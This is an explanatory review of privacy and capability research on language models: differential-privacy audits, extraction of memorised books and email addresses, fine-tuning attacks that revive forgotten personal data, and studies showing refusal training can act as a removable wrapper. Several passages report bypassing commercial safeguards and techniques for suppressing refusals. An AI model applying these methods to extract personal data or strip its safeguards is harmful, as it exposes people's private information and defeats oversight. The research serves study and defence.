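
### Whether ε means the same for every base model

Tramèr and colleagues accept that the fine-tuning data gets the promised protection. Rinberg and Pawelczyk, in *When is Differentially Private Finetuning Private?*, question how much that protection is worth. Differential privacy is not meant to limit what an outsider can infer about someone from general knowledge. For example, if a medical study shows that smoking causes cancer, an insurer may charge a smoker more, whether or not the smoker took part in the study.

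People normally decide what to reveal based on what they think others know. Rinberg and Pawelczyk argue that this doesn't work with models trained on the whole internet, because almost anything could be part of their background knowledge. They cite the finding that pregnancy can change a woman's sense of taste. A very observant colleague might guess from someone's snacks that she is pregnant, and a model may have learned many such links.

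Rinberg and Pawelczyk conclude that a hospital can't judge from ε alone how easily someone could attack the model. The hospital also needs to know how closely the fine-tuning data resembles the pretraining data and how capable the model is. ε alone is more informative the less the hospital's notes resemble text on the web. Rinberg and Pawelczyk ran no experiments of their own and describe the paper as work in progress. Their evidence on capability comes from earlier tests in which models had to supply email addresses from the Enron collection. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 in most settings, and both improved when the prompt included examples.

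If a capable model guesses Anna's diagnosis from her symptoms, it may do so equally well without her note, and no value of ε would prevent that. A separate claim is that attacks on the notes themselves succeed more often when the base model already knows similar text. The proved limit stays the same, but real attacks may come closer to it.

Other evidence also indicates that the gap between the limit and what real attacks achieve varies. *Why Does Differential Privacy with Large Epsilon Defend Against Practical Membership Inference* (Lowy, Li and colleagues, 2024) shows that a large ε often gives strong protection against realistic attackers. But *Empirical Privacy Variance* reports that when developers adjust training settings to get the most useful model at a fixed ε, they often make its practical privacy worse.

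### A benchmark of privately fine-tuned models

Marek, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models*, ran an experiment close to the one Rinberg and Pawelczyk had proposed. They needed models with public pretraining data, so they used seven Pythia and GPT-Neo models with 70 million to 1.4 billion weights. These were trained on the Pile, an 800-gigabyte collection of mostly English text. They also used two OLMo models trained on other open corpora.

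They fine-tuned the Pile models on six datasets. One consisted of books from the Pile. Three others consisted of books, code and Enron emails, respectively, from the same sources as the Pile's training data, but the Pile's creators had held them back from training. The last two, SAMSum (chat dialogues with summaries) and German Wikipedia, were unlike the Pile. They also compared four fine-tuning methods: training all the weights, training only the last layer, LoRA, and prefix tuning, which trains a short sequence of vectors that the model processes before the text.

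The paper's main attack compares how well the fine-tuned model and a reference model predict a text. If the fine-tuned model's advantage over the reference is unusually large compared with its advantage on other texts, the text was probably in the fine-tuning data. The strongest version uses a "shadow" model as the reference, which the attacker fine-tunes from the same base model in the same way, on a different part of the same fine-tuning data. A weaker but more realistic version uses the untouched base model, which anyone can download.

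The table gives average AUCs for Pythia 1B, the most closely studied model. ε = ∞ means fine-tuning without differential privacy. The first row shows the highest AUC the guarantee allows, ignoring δ.

| | ε = ∞ | ε = 8 | ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest AUC the guarantee allows | 1 | 0.9997 | 0.525 |
| Shadow model, text unlike the Pile | 0.98 | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| Shadow model, text like the Pile | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.64 |
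| Base model as reference, text unlike the Pile | 0.88 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Base model as reference, text like the Pile | 0.97 | 0.55 | 0.51 |

Marek and colleagues conclude that privacy risk increases when the fine-tuning data resembles the pretraining data, even if the two don't overlap. At ε = 8, the average AUC across four fine-tuning methods fits that claim, rising from 0.73 on text unlike the pretraining data to 0.78 on text that resembles it. The effect depends heavily on the method, though. AUC rises from 0.63 to 0.90 with prefix tuning, from 0.64 to 0.71 with LoRA, and from 0.77 to 0.80 with full fine-tuning, but falls from 0.87 to 0.70 when only the last layer is trained.

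The pattern holds in six of the seven Pile models, usually by a small margin, and GPT-Neo 1.3B is the exception. It is less consistent across individual datasets. For example, SAMSum, one of the unfamiliar sets, averages 0.78 on Pythia 1B, the same as the familiar ones. These results give Rinberg and Pawelczyk some support, but not enough for a hospital to work out its own risk from how closely its notes resemble the web.

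Direct overlap made no clear difference. At ε = 8, books that were in the Pile averaged 0.76, and similar books that weren't averaged 0.77. All the books in the first group were in the Pile, and the attacker only had to tell which ones Marek and colleagues had also used for fine-tuning. The test therefore didn't measure how much a model reveals from both stages together about someone like Clara, whose blog was in the pretraining data.

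### Scores higher than the guarantee allows

The scores at ε = 0.1 have a more basic problem. Suppose an attack wrongly flags a share f of the non-members. Under pure ε-differential privacy, it can correctly flag at most e^ε × f of the members, and also at most 1 − e^(−ε) × (1 − f). The area under the curve that these two limits allow gives the highest possible AUC:

AUC ≤ e^ε / (1 + e^ε)

At ε = 0.1 the limit is about 0.525, but the average on familiar text was 0.64. With the shadow model, 20 of the 24 combinations of dataset and method for Pythia 1B exceed the limit. Full fine-tuning on computer code reached 0.80. A nonzero δ raises the limit slightly, but δ would have to be about 0.13 to allow 0.64, which is thousands of times larger than anyone would normally choose.

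An experiment can't disprove a theorem, so either the training didn't really have ε = 0.1, or the score measured something besides the effect of one protected record on the finished model. Marek and colleagues don't discuss the limit, but their paper contains several clues.

The excess almost disappears when the attacker uses the base model as the reference, with none of the 24 combinations for Pythia 1B above 0.52. This is the best clue to the cause, and it points to the shadow model. Marek and colleagues write that their attacker knows exactly how they split the data, and that the shadow model was trained on a different part of it. They don't specify whether that part included the non-member texts. If it did, the shadow model would predict those texts better, so the fine-tuned model would seem to have an advantage on the members. The attack could then beat guessing even against a model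 trained on neither group.

That would not contradict the guarantee, which limits only how much the finished model can change the attacker's odds. An attacker whose shadow model already reveals who is in which group doesn't start at even odds. Marek and colleagues could check this by running the same attack on the untouched base model. If the score were still 0.64, none of it would come from the private fine-tuning.

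In some datasets, the members and non-members may also have differed before training. A simple attack without a reference model scored 0.57 against GPT-Neo 1.3B fine-tuned with LoRA on Enron emails, and the score was the same at ε = 0.1, at ε = 8 and without privacy. If the attack were detecting an effect of training, its score should have risen as the noise decreased.

The unit of protection could matter too. Marek and colleagues joined all the texts in a dataset and cut them into pieces of 256 tokens, and the guarantee covers one piece. If many pieces of the same book ended up on the same side of the split, an attacker could recognise the book instead of the piece. By the group privacy rule, six pieces at ε = 0.1 have a combined ε of 0.6, which allows an AUC of about 0.65. *Investigating Membership Inference Attacks* (2020) found that its attacks exceeded the limit for independent records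 when the training records depended on one another.

The shadow model can't be the whole explanation, though. In another test, which uses no reference model, Marek and colleagues planted short strings of tokens in 1% of the fine-tuning pieces and checked whether the model preferred the planted string to 256 alternatives. Guessing gives a score of about 1.44 and perfect recognition gives 8. At ε = 0.1, most methods scored close to guessing, but full fine-tuning averaged 3.74 for random strings in familiar text, compared with 1.56 at the looser setting of ε = 8. The planted strings in each dataset came from the same ten tokens, so the model may have learned them as a group, which the guarantee allows. But that doesn't explain why the stricter setting gave the higher score. There may also be an error in the private training or in the calculation of ε.

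The scores at ε = 8 are easier to accept because almost any AUC is within the limit there, but they are still hard to interpret if the shadow model inflates them. A realistic attacker who has only the base model got an AUC of 0.51 to 0.55. That is an average, so a few unusual records could be much more exposed than the rest. Abascal and colleagues make the same point, so they also report how many members an attack finds when it wrongly flags very few non-members.

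Marek and colleagues recommend an ε below 0.1 for practical protection. The scores don't justify that advice until someone explains the excess, and following it would worsen the model's predictions. At ε = 0.1, Pythia 1B on average predicted new text from all six datasets slightly worse than it had before fine-tuning. A hospital that chose this setting might as well use the base model and keep its notes out of training.

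### Audits and regulators

Whatever the cause of the high scores, Marek and colleagues are right that testing only one stage can be misleading. They propose four audits. Each is a game in which one coin toss decides whether a record goes into the pretraining data and another decides whether it goes into the fine-tuning data. The attacker then guesses the result.

In the first audit, the attacker gets the base model and guesses whether the record was in the pretraining data. In the second, which is the audit for Anna's note, the attacker gets only the fine-tuned model and guesses whether the record was in the fine-tuning data.

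The third is a joint audit in which the attacker has both models. In its three versions, the attacker knows that the record was absent from pretraining, knows that it was present, or knows only that it was in both datasets or in neither. The last version is closest to Clara's case, although her blog and her note are different texts.

In the fourth audit, which is Ben's case, the attacker again has both models, knows that the record was not used in fine-tuning, and guesses whether it was in the pretraining data. Fine-tuning can't make Ben any safer here, because an attacker who has the base model can ignore the fine-tuned one. It could help him only if the base model were secret, as in the experiments by Abascal and colleagues.

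European regulators also look at both pretraining and fine-tuning. In its December 2024 Opinion 28/2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, said that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous. A model counts as anonymous only if it is very unlikely that anyone could extract personal data about the people in its training data, or obtain such data through queries, even by accident. Assessors have to consider all the means someone is reasonably likely to use.

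The Board lists differential privacy among the measures that can help and membership inference among the attacks that developers should test. But its standard applies to everyone whose personal data went into the model, including Ben, so a hospital in the EU can't show that the whole model is anonymous by citing ε = 1 for its notes. The Board also treats the public availability of data as only one of several factors in deciding whether people could reasonably have expected this use of it. An organisation that deploys somebody else's model should check appropriately that the developer didn't train it unlawfully.

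The NIST guidelines are narrower, covering only how to judge a claim of differential privacy. The hospital's claim about its notes could satisfy them and still give Ben no protection.

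## Memorised pretraining text after alignment and further fine-tuning

Ben could use membership inference to find out whether his forum page was in the pretraining data, but he probably cares more about whether the model will print his address. A model has memorised a piece of training data if its weights store it in some recoverable form. Extraction means getting the model to output that piece, word for word or nearly so. Whether extraction succeeds depends on who is trying and how, as well as on what the weights store. If the hospital asks its model for Ben's address and the model refuses, the address may still be in the weights, and a different attempt may extract it.

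### What counts as extraction

Researchers usually test for extraction with text they know was in the training data. *How Much Do Code Language Models Remember?* (Salerno, Al-Kaswan and Izadi, 2025) uses a common definition. A text s is extractable with k tokens of context if the training data contains a k-token passage p followed directly by s, and the model outputs s when it is prompted with p and always picks the most likely next token. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard test, in which p and s are 50 tokens each and the output must match s exactly.

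The threshold is 50 tokens, or about 37 English words, because shorter matches can easily be coincidences. Suppose a model has never seen a passage but guesses each next token correctly half the time, because grammar and context leave few choices. It would get a five-word phrase of about seven tokens right once in 128 tries, and 50 tokens right about once in 10¹⁵ tries. With 100 tries at each, it would probably get the short phrase right at least once, but almost certainly not the 50 tokens.

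Some text is so predictable that even a 50-token match is weak evidence of memorisation. Salerno and colleagues tested StarCoder2, an open model for computer code, on Java files that were not in its pretraining data. The smallest version completed 120 of 917 samples exactly, and 107 of those were licence notices, which programmers copy between projects.

A successful extraction of distinctive text shows that the weights contain it, but a failed one shows much less. Salerno and colleagues also took 1,000 Java passages that StarCoder2 had seen in pretraining. Given 100 tokens of context, the largest version reproduced the next 50 tokens in 45.5% of cases. Given 250 tokens, it managed 54.9%. The weights were the same both times, so at least 94 passages that failed the first test were in the model all along. An extraction rate is therefore a lower bound on memorisation. (These rates are high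 partly because each passage had more than three duplicates in the pretraining data, and models memorise repeated text more easily.)

### Chat training and whole books

Alignment, the fine-tuning that turns a base model into a helpful and well-behaved chatbot, makes failed extractions more common, because a chatbot may decline to recite text that a base model would continue. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) showed that these failures can be misleading. ChatGPT very rarely output long passages of its training data in normal use, but it did so about 150 times as often when given an input that made it stop behaving like a chatbot. An input can't add anything to the weights, so the chat training must have made memorised text rarer in the output without removing it from the weights. A later version of the work, published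 at the ICLR conference in 2025, got similar results by fine-tuning the chat behaviour away.

In August and September 2025, Ahmed and colleagues tried to extract 11 in-copyright books from four commercial models, counting only long, nearly verbatim passages. They got 76.8% of the first Harry Potter book from Gemini 2.5 Pro and 70.3% from Grok 3 without having to bypass safeguards. After bypassing the safeguards of the other two models, they got 95.8% of it from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. Claude also produced almost all of a second in-copyright book and of two books in the public domain.

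Harry Potter is an extreme case. Ahmed and colleagues mostly chose books that an open-weight model had heavily memorised, according to an earlier study, yet most of their experiments extracted 10% or less. They also used different settings for each model, so the figures don't show which model memorised the most.

The 4.0% for GPT-4.1 is especially easy to misread because the model wrote out part of the first chapter and then refused to continue. The figure shows where the refusal began, and we don't know how much of the remaining text the weights hold. Newer models have since replaced all four. Their developers may have reduced memorisation or improved the safeguards, and it is hard to distinguish the two with a test like this one.

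### Recovering forgotten text by fine-tuning

If a model has memorised something but no longer outputs it, more training may bring it back, even if the training data doesn't contain it. The reason lies in the gradients. Let g_T be the gradient of the model's error on a forgotten target, such as a person's email address, and g_S the gradient on the fine-tuning examples. A small training step of size η against g_S changes the error on the target by approximately

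−η × ⟨g_T, g_S⟩

where ⟨g_T, g_S⟩ is large and positive if the two gradients point in similar directions. Training on other people's email addresses can therefore reduce the error on the target's address, because both tasks use many of the same weights. A lower error doesn't guarantee that the model will print the address, but it makes this more likely.

Chen, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *The Janus Interface*, were the first to show this for personal information. Their attack fine-tunes a model on a few genuine pairs of names and email addresses from its training data, then asks it for other people's addresses. After fine-tuning on 10 pairs through OpenAI's own service, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave nearly 70% of the addresses correctly, and the attack cost less than $20. In the older GPT-2 models, they found that the internal representations of forgotten pairs had largely survived in every layer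 but the last, which fine-tuning on a few genuine pairs helped to rebuild.

The success rate varied greatly with the kind of information. Chen and colleagues got GPT-2 to output up to 35% of the email addresses in the Enron collection, but only 2% of the social security numbers in another dataset. One likely reason is that company email addresses follow a pattern. A model that has learned the pattern from ten examples can guess an address it has never seen, and a correct guess looks the same as a memorised address.

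### A test that separates memory from guessing

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Sleeping Secrets*, ran an experiment that can distinguish between the two. They trained six small language models on 3,000 pairs of names and email addresses from the Enron collection, and then on Wikipedia articles, which made the models forget some of the pairs. They measured recovery on 100 of the pairs, the targets.

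Their attacker has the model's weights but no genuine pairs of names and email addresses. The attacker uses the model to generate email addresses for a list of names, keeps the 50 results that are most likely under the model, and trains a LoRA adapter on them without checking whether they are correct. The table gives the percentage of target addresses that each model produced, and the last column gives the percentage when the attacker trains on 50 genuine pairs instead.

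| Model | Before the attack | After training on its own proposals | After training on genuine pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 23 | 40.3 | 46.3 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 42 | 63.0 | 66.3 |
| GPT-2 Large | 55 | 72.0 | 77.0 |
| OPT-1.3B | 21 | 30.0 | 69.7 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 52 | 58.0 | 74.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 40 | 53.3 | no matched run |

The gains from the model's own proposals range from 6 to 21 percentage points. By themselves, they don't show that the weights still held the addresses, because Li and colleagues derived each name from the address (alice.smith became "Alice Smith"), and a model can often work out the address from the name.

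They therefore trained another copy of GPT-2 Medium in the same way but left out the 100 targets. This copy got 13 of the 100 addresses right, presumably by guessing from the names. It still got 13% right after they attached the add-ons that had raised the original model from 42% to 63%.

If the add-ons had only taught the naming pattern, they should have helped the copy too. The 21 extra addresses seem to have depended on the original model's earlier training on the targets, and the Wikipedia articles had hidden the effects of that training without undoing them. But the control doesn't prove that the weights stored each full address. The model may have kept only part of each address, such as the domain name, and combined it with the naming pattern.

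The add-ons were also trained on the original model's weights, and might work badly with any others. One could check this with the other 2,900 pairs, which both models had seen. If the add-ons also help the copy recall those pairs, that would rule out this problem.

Two further tests suggest that the fine-tuning revived a general skill rather than taught particular answers. In the first, Li and colleagues built the training examples from invented people who did not appear in the 3,000 pairs. GPT-2 Medium's recovery rate still rose from 42% to 57.3%, although none of the proposals contained a target address. In the second, they shuffled the names so they no longer matched the proposed addresses, and recovery was again 63%. When they replaced the questions about named people with a generic question, the gain disappeared.

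### Where recovery fails

The attack recovered no more addresses when they were impossible to guess. Li and colleagues paired invented names with random 12-character addresses. A model that had learned 95% of these reproduced only 1% after training on Wikipedia, and the attack did not raise that figure. Phone numbers and cryptocurrency keys resemble these random strings more than they resemble office email addresses, so the result is fairly reassuring for people with secrets of that kind.

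But it doesn't prove that the random strings had gone. In another experiment, Li and colleagues removed all addresses at enron.com, which made the rest harder to guess. Training on the model's own proposals then brought no clear gain. Recovery was 46% before and between 42% and 50% after, depending on how they selected the proposals. Training on genuine pairs raised recovery to 80.7%. An attacker without genuine pairs would therefore have concluded that there was little left to find.

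The attack also failed after explicit unlearning. Li and colleagues used negative preference optimisation, which trains a model to make chosen answers less likely. After a moderate amount of this training, GPT-2 Medium gave 71.0% of the target addresses before the attack and 71.3% after it. More training reduced this to 32%, which anyone could still get by asking, and the attack did not change that figure. Unlearning therefore resisted this attack better than ordinary forgetting did. The result covers one model and one unlearning method, and Li and colleagues cite other work in which later fine-tuning did reverse unlearning.

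These experiments all imitate pretraining on a small scale. The models were trained on 3,000 similar pairs shortly before the attack, so Ben can't use the results to estimate how likely a model is to keep an address that appeared once in a web corpus.

### The dispute over Alignment Whack-a-Mole

In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) make a much stronger claim about current commercial systems. They fine-tuned DeepSeek-V3.1, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro to expand plot summaries into prose, and report that the models then reproduced up to 85–90% of copyrighted books that were not in the fine-tuning data. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and Gemini through the services that OpenAI and Google offer to customers.

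In one experiment, the fine-tuning data consisted only of novels by Haruki Murakami, and the test covered 51 books by 32 other authors. Any long passage reproduced from those books must have come from earlier training. Fine-tuning on public-domain books worked about as well for extracting such passages, while fine-tuning on synthetic stories worked much less well.

The dispute is about how they measured the 85–90%. They divided each book into excerpts and had GPT-4o summarise each one at about half its length. The fine-tuned model then generated 100 expansions of each summary. They calculated the share of the book's words that fell within any match of at least five words between the book and the expansions, after removing matches that also appeared in the summary.

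Critics of this measure object that five words is far below the usual threshold, particularly when a model gets 100 tries at each excerpt. Another objection is that the summary may reveal some of the text, since it names the characters, tells the events in order and often uses the author's own words. A good writer could arrive at some of the same short phrases from it without having memorised anything. Removing five-word overlaps with the summary doesn't prevent this, because the model can take the words from different parts of it. Running the procedure on books published after the models were trained would check for this, because every match would be a false positive.

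GPT-4o's coverage of Kazuo Ishiguro's *Never Let Me Go* rose from 8% before fine-tuning to 61% afterwards. Its answers included 117 verbatim passages of more than 20 words, and one answer contained 225 consecutive words of the novel. DeepSeek's coverage of Sally Rooney's *Normal People* was 39%, but its longest verbatim passage was only 18 words. Although both percentages use the same measure, only GPT-4o's is accompanied by convincing evidence of memorisation.

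The November 2026 version of the paper doesn't cite this criticism, but it includes three checks that are relevant to it. One, a breakdown of matches by length, supports the critics because most of the coverage comes from matches of five to nine words.

Liu and colleagues also compared books with text that the models had written for unrelated books. Average coverage was 11.1%, compared with 35.2% when they fine-tuned on the same author's other books and 48.5% when they fine-tuned on Murakami and tested on other authors' books. Chance matches could therefore account for about a quarter to a third of the average score. But the models wrote the unrelated text from summaries of different books, so this comparison doesn't measure how much of a book's text its own summary reveals.

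The remaining check does concern the summaries. Across 73,170 combinations of excerpt and model, Liu and colleagues found almost no correlation between a summary's overlap with its excerpt and the length of the longest match. This is useful evidence about long matches but little evidence about the short ones that make up most of the coverage. None of the three checks uses books published after the models were trained.

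The experiment with synthetic stories is also inconclusive. Liu and colleagues' conference abstract describes extraction after this fine-tuning as "near-zero", but GPT-4o's outputs still covered 19.4% of Margaret Atwood's *The Handmaid's Tale*, up from 6.3% before any fine-tuning. If 19.4% counts as near zero, a similar score can't be evidence of memorisation elsewhere. The phrase no longer appears in the November abstract.

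The headline figure is therefore not a reliable estimate of how much of a book the weights contain. A reader also could not use the method to get a free copy, since writing the summaries and ordering the fragments both require already having the book.

The critics accept, however, that a model couldn't piece together 200 consecutive words from a summary. DeepSeek reproduced more than 400 consecutive words of an essay by Joan Didion, and the longest passage in the study exceeds 460 words. Of GPT-4o's verbatim passages of more than 20 words, 40% came from a different part of the book than the summary described, so that summary is unlikely to have supplied them. The models may have learned some of this text from excerpts on websites rather than complete copies of the books, but either way they learned it before Liu and colleagues fine-tuned them.

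The study also tested one open-weight model, Llama 3.1 405B, at each stage of training. Coverage was 92% in the base model, fell to between 10.5% and 24.5% in the version Meta trained to follow instructions, and rose to between 49.7% and 80.3% after further fine-tuning. The exact values have the same weaknesses as the other coverage figures, but chance matches of around 11% can't explain changes this large. Leakage from the summaries probably accounts for part of the rise. The drop after Meta's instruction training resembles what Nasr and colleagues inferred for ChatGPT, whose base model they couldn't examine.

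### When fine-tuning makes text harder to extract

Fine-tuning can also have the opposite effect. Salerno and colleagues trained StarCoder2 on 20,000 Java files to complete lines of code, then repeated their test with the 1,000 pretraining passages. The table shows the percentage of passages that each version reproduced exactly when given 100 tokens of context.

| Model | Base model | After one pass through the files | After two | After three |
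|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoder2-3B | 38.9 | 8.7 | 10.8 | 10.5 |
| StarCoder2-7B | 39.5 | 1.5 | 11.0 | 11.6 |
| StarCoder2-15B | 45.5 | 14.5 | 14.3 | 15.5 |

Salerno and colleagues report that the share of test samples that could be extracted from the largest model fell from 45.5% to 15.5%, which means about two thirds of the previously extractable samples could no longer be extracted. They give this proportion as 30%, but 30 is the drop in percentage points across the whole test set.

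The steepest losses were among licence notices. The smallest base model could reproduce 69% of these before fine-tuning and only 6% after. For dictionaries and similar blocks of data, the share fell from 76% to 19%. A plausible explanation is that the fine-tuning files came from projects with strict "copyleft" licences, which StarCoder2's developers had excluded from the pretraining data. After training on thousands of these files, the model may have begun to write the new notices in place of the old ones, which could happen without the model losing the old text.

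The 7B model gives a more direct reason to doubt that the passages had been erased. It reproduced only 1.5% of the pretraining passages after one pass through the new files, but 11.0% after two. Salerno and colleagues had excluded the test passages from the fine-tuning data, so the model could not have relearned them. Around 95 passages that seemed lost after the first pass must therefore have left enough information in the weights for the model to complete them after the second.

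Salerno and colleagues tested the models only by prompting and didn't try to recover the remaining passages with targeted fine-tuning. Whether further training makes Ben's address harder or easier to extract could depend on the data the hospital uses. Appointment transcripts might make it harder, and a later round of training on names and addresses might make it easier again.

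## Behaviour and capability: what fine-tuning changes inside a model

If a model stops printing an address after one round of training and prints it again after the next, the address was probably in the weights all along. Skills may also remain in a model that has stopped showing them. For example, fine-tuning can teach the hospital's model to refuse questions about pathogens without removing its ability to answer them.

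### Behaviour, disposition, knowledge and capability

Behaviour is what a model outputs for a particular input under particular settings. A disposition is a tendency to respond in a certain way across a range of inputs, including inputs nobody has tried. Knowledge is information stored in the weights that the model can use. A capability is something a model can do, even if it doesn't do it by default.

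The boundaries between these are not always clear. Suppose the hospital's model refuses all 100 harmful requests in an English test but answers the same requests in Welsh. The hospital has correctly described the model's behaviour on the test. But whether the model is disposed to refuse harmful requests depends on which requests are meant, and any refusal rate is an average over the requests someone chose to include.

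It can also be hard to tell whether a model is disposed to fail or unable to succeed. A model might solve a certain maths problem once in 500 attempts. A user with a program that checks answers can run the model a few thousand times and keep a correct one, so the model can solve the problem for that user but not for someone who has to rely on its first answer.

A model might recite every step of a laboratory protocol but be unable to help work out why a culture died. That model could be dangerous if used by a trained biologist, who may need only the protocol, but useless to a beginner, who also needs help when the protocol fails.

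### One model with two sets of safeguards

Two of Anthropic's products show how much behaviour can differ when the underlying capability is the same. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Anyone can use Fable, which has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards, while organisations have to apply for access to Mythos. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on Anthropic's safety documentation, Mowshowitz (2026) also describes the safeguards as the only difference.

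These safeguards seem to be outside the model's weights. When Anthropic launched the original Fable 5 in June 2026, it described them as classifiers, separate AI systems that look for signs of misuse and stop Fable from responding. A less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for version 5.1 also describes classifiers that block requests. Version 5.2 probably works the same way.

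In a test where the classifiers blocked responses outright, Fable 5 made no progress on offensive cybersecurity tasks. Yet Anthropic described Mythos 5, which has the same weights, as having the strongest cybersecurity capabilities of any model in the world. Fable's score of zero was accurate for the product but gave no information about what the weights could do. Anthropic was right to test Mythos when judging how dangerous version 5.1 was.

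The capability survives here because a separate classifier doesn't change the model. The hospital's refusal training does change the weights, so it could in principle have removed the capability too. Researchers have to look inside the network to find out whether it did.

### A definition of capability that looks inside the network

Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, start from a formal definition of capability. They split each input x into two parts. One part, x_i, identifies the task, such as "count the a's", and the other, x_d, is the data, such as the string "abcab". A capability C corresponds to a function f_C that gives the right output for the data, which is 2 in this case. A model M with L layers has the capability if, for every input in a stated domain, there is a layer l for which

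Read_l(M(x)) = f_C(x_d)

Read_l is a linear readout, which computes weighted sums of the network's internal values at layer l. Under this definition, the model can count a's if one such sum gives the right count for every string in the domain, such as 2 for "abcab", even if the model prints 3 for that string.

The definition of a capability includes its domain because the capability may not extend beyond it. For example, an 8-bit adder can add only numbers that fit in 8 bits.

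The definition is looser than the everyday meaning of "capability" because a readout might find an answer that the model computes but never uses, and stricter because one mistake anywhere in the domain disqualifies the model. Jain and colleagues call it idealised and say it suits tasks like counting. It would be much harder to apply to writing a persuasive letter, where no function gives a single right output.

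Suppose a model already computes f_C(x_d). Fine-tuning might make it output g(f_C(x_d)) instead, where g is a simple change. This g is called a wrapper if the result gives the right answers on the fine-tuning data but not on the task in general. If removing the wrapper, or training the model to forget it, brings back the old skill, this is called a revival. A refusal could work the same way, with a g that replaces a harmful answer with an apology.

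### Counting a's and b's

Jain and colleagues tested this on models that count letters. They built some of the models with Tracr, which compiles a short program into the weights of a transformer, the type of network used for language models. They therefore knew exactly what the Tracr models computed before fine-tuning.

They trained the others from scratch on strings generated by a formal grammar. Each string came with tokens that named the task, such as counting a particular letter. In pretraining, the models mostly counted a's. They counted b's in 0.1%, 10% or 30% of the counting examples, depending on the model.

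They then fine-tuned the models to count b's, and planted a shortcut in the data. In some runs, every fine-tuning string had exactly one more b than a, so a model could always answer correctly by counting the a's, as before, and adding one. In other runs, the pattern held for 80% of the strings, half of them, or none.

Models that had rarely counted b's in pretraining took the shortcut, and afterwards did well only on strings that followed the pattern. Models that had counted b's more often learned to count them properly, even when the shortcut worked on most of the fine-tuning strings. Fine-tuning seems to have used whatever relevant skill the model already had.

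The models that took the shortcut also became much worse at counting a's. From their outputs alone, they seemed to have lost the skill. Jain and colleagues used three methods to check whether they had.

They first tried pruning, which means deleting parts of the network, and searched for the neurons whose removal most improved the counting of a's. When the fine-tuning had used a small learning rate (the size of each training step), deleting 5 to 15 neurons brought the skill back, and performance on the new task fell correspondingly. This is what one would expect if a few neurons had been adding one to a count that the rest of the network still computed.

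Next they trained linear probes, simple readouts like the one in the definition, on the output of each layer. In most settings, a probe could recover the number of a's from the fine-tuned model about as well as from the original. Probing alone would be fairly weak evidence, because a probe is trained and might learn some of the counting itself. Jain and colleagues used several tools because, as they acknowledge, each has pitfalls.

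Finally, they tried reverse fine-tuning, training the fine-tuned model on its old task again. Any network can learn to count a's eventually, so to distinguish revival from ordinary learning, they compared the model with one that had been pretrained to count b's and was now learning to count a's.

Models with plenty of practice at b's recovered the old skill after 100 to 1,000 training steps. Models that had learned the shortcut needed about 3,000. The control needed 4,500, and succeeded only with the larger of two learning rates. The result for the shortcut models matters most because they are the ones with wrappers, but 3,000 steps is not dramatically fewer than 4,500. Pruning gives much stronger evidence that the skill had survived in these models.

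The learning rate affected the results throughout. The two rates used were a tenth and a hundredth of the average rate in pretraining. At the higher one, probes recovered the number of a's less well from models that had rarely counted b's. In the compiled models, the network kept attending to the a's after fine-tuning unless the rate was high and there was no shortcut to exploit. Fine-tuning can therefore change the underlying computation, but it tended not to when a small adjustment was enough to fit the data.

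### Stories without twists

Jain and colleagues repeated some of these tests on small language models that write simple children's stories. Pretraining taught the models to include features such as foreshadowing, a bad ending or a plot twist on request. The researchers used three fine-tuning methods to stop the models from writing twists, then trained the models to write them again.

The simplest deletion method, fine-tuning on stories without twists, barely worked. Depending on the learning rate, 44% or 69% of the model's stories still had a twist. A stricter method that added randomisation reduced the share to 12%. After 30 steps of reverse fine-tuning, it rose back to 56% at the higher learning rate and 44% at the lower one. A control model whose pretraining data contained no twists also started at 12%, and reached 31% after 30 steps. By 3,000 steps it had caught up, at 81%.

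These percentages are less precise than they look. All but one of the 28 in the results are rounded multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests that each comes from only 16 stories. If so, 56% against 31% is nine stories against five. The measurements of training error are better evidence. On stories with twists, the fine-tuned models' error fell within 30 to 300 steps to a level that the controls never reached.

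### From toy models to large ones

None of the numbers should carry over to a large language model, so a commercial chatbot's refusals are unlikely to be found in 5 to 15 neurons. Unlike real safety training, the counting task also had one right answer and a shortcut that the researchers had planted.

A model can lose a behaviour completely and keep the skill behind it, and that possibility does carry over. A single clear example is enough to show that failing a behavioural test doesn't prove a capability is gone. The need for a control also carries over, because fast relearning is evidence of a surviving skill only if a comparable model without the skill learns it more slowly.

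Large models show a similar pattern in memorised text. Llama 3.1 405B reproduced much less of a book after Meta's instruction training, then much more after further fine-tuning. But fine-tuning might affect a skill, such as planning a cyberattack, differently from memorised text.

### Where refusals sit

If refusal works like a wrapper, it should be possible to find it in a small part of the network. Much of the earlier work looked at activations, the values a network computes while it processes a prompt. *Localizing Safety Alignment* (Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari, 2026) describes a study in which deleting a single direction in the activations suppressed refusals, and adding it made the model refuse harmless requests. A later study found several such directions.

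Zong and colleagues took pairs of models with the same architecture, one trained to refuse and one not, and copied selected weights from the first into the second. They tested the hybrids on up to 30 harmful prompts from each of three collections, choosing prompts that the safety-trained model refused and the other answered. A model with no weights copied would therefore refuse none of the prompts, and one with every weight copied would refuse all of them.

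The comparison covers the two kinds of weights that make up most of a transformer. Attention weights control how information moves between tokens, and MLP weights process each token's representation separately. The table shows the number of refusals out of 30.

| Safety-trained model | Weights copied | TwinPrompt | SGXSTest | AdvBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RealSafe-R1-7B | Attention | 5 | 2 | 10 |
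| RealSafe-R1-7B | MLP | 19 | 17 | 27 |
| saferlhf_ultra_sft | Attention | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| saferlhf_ultra_sft | MLP | 21 | 4 | 17 |

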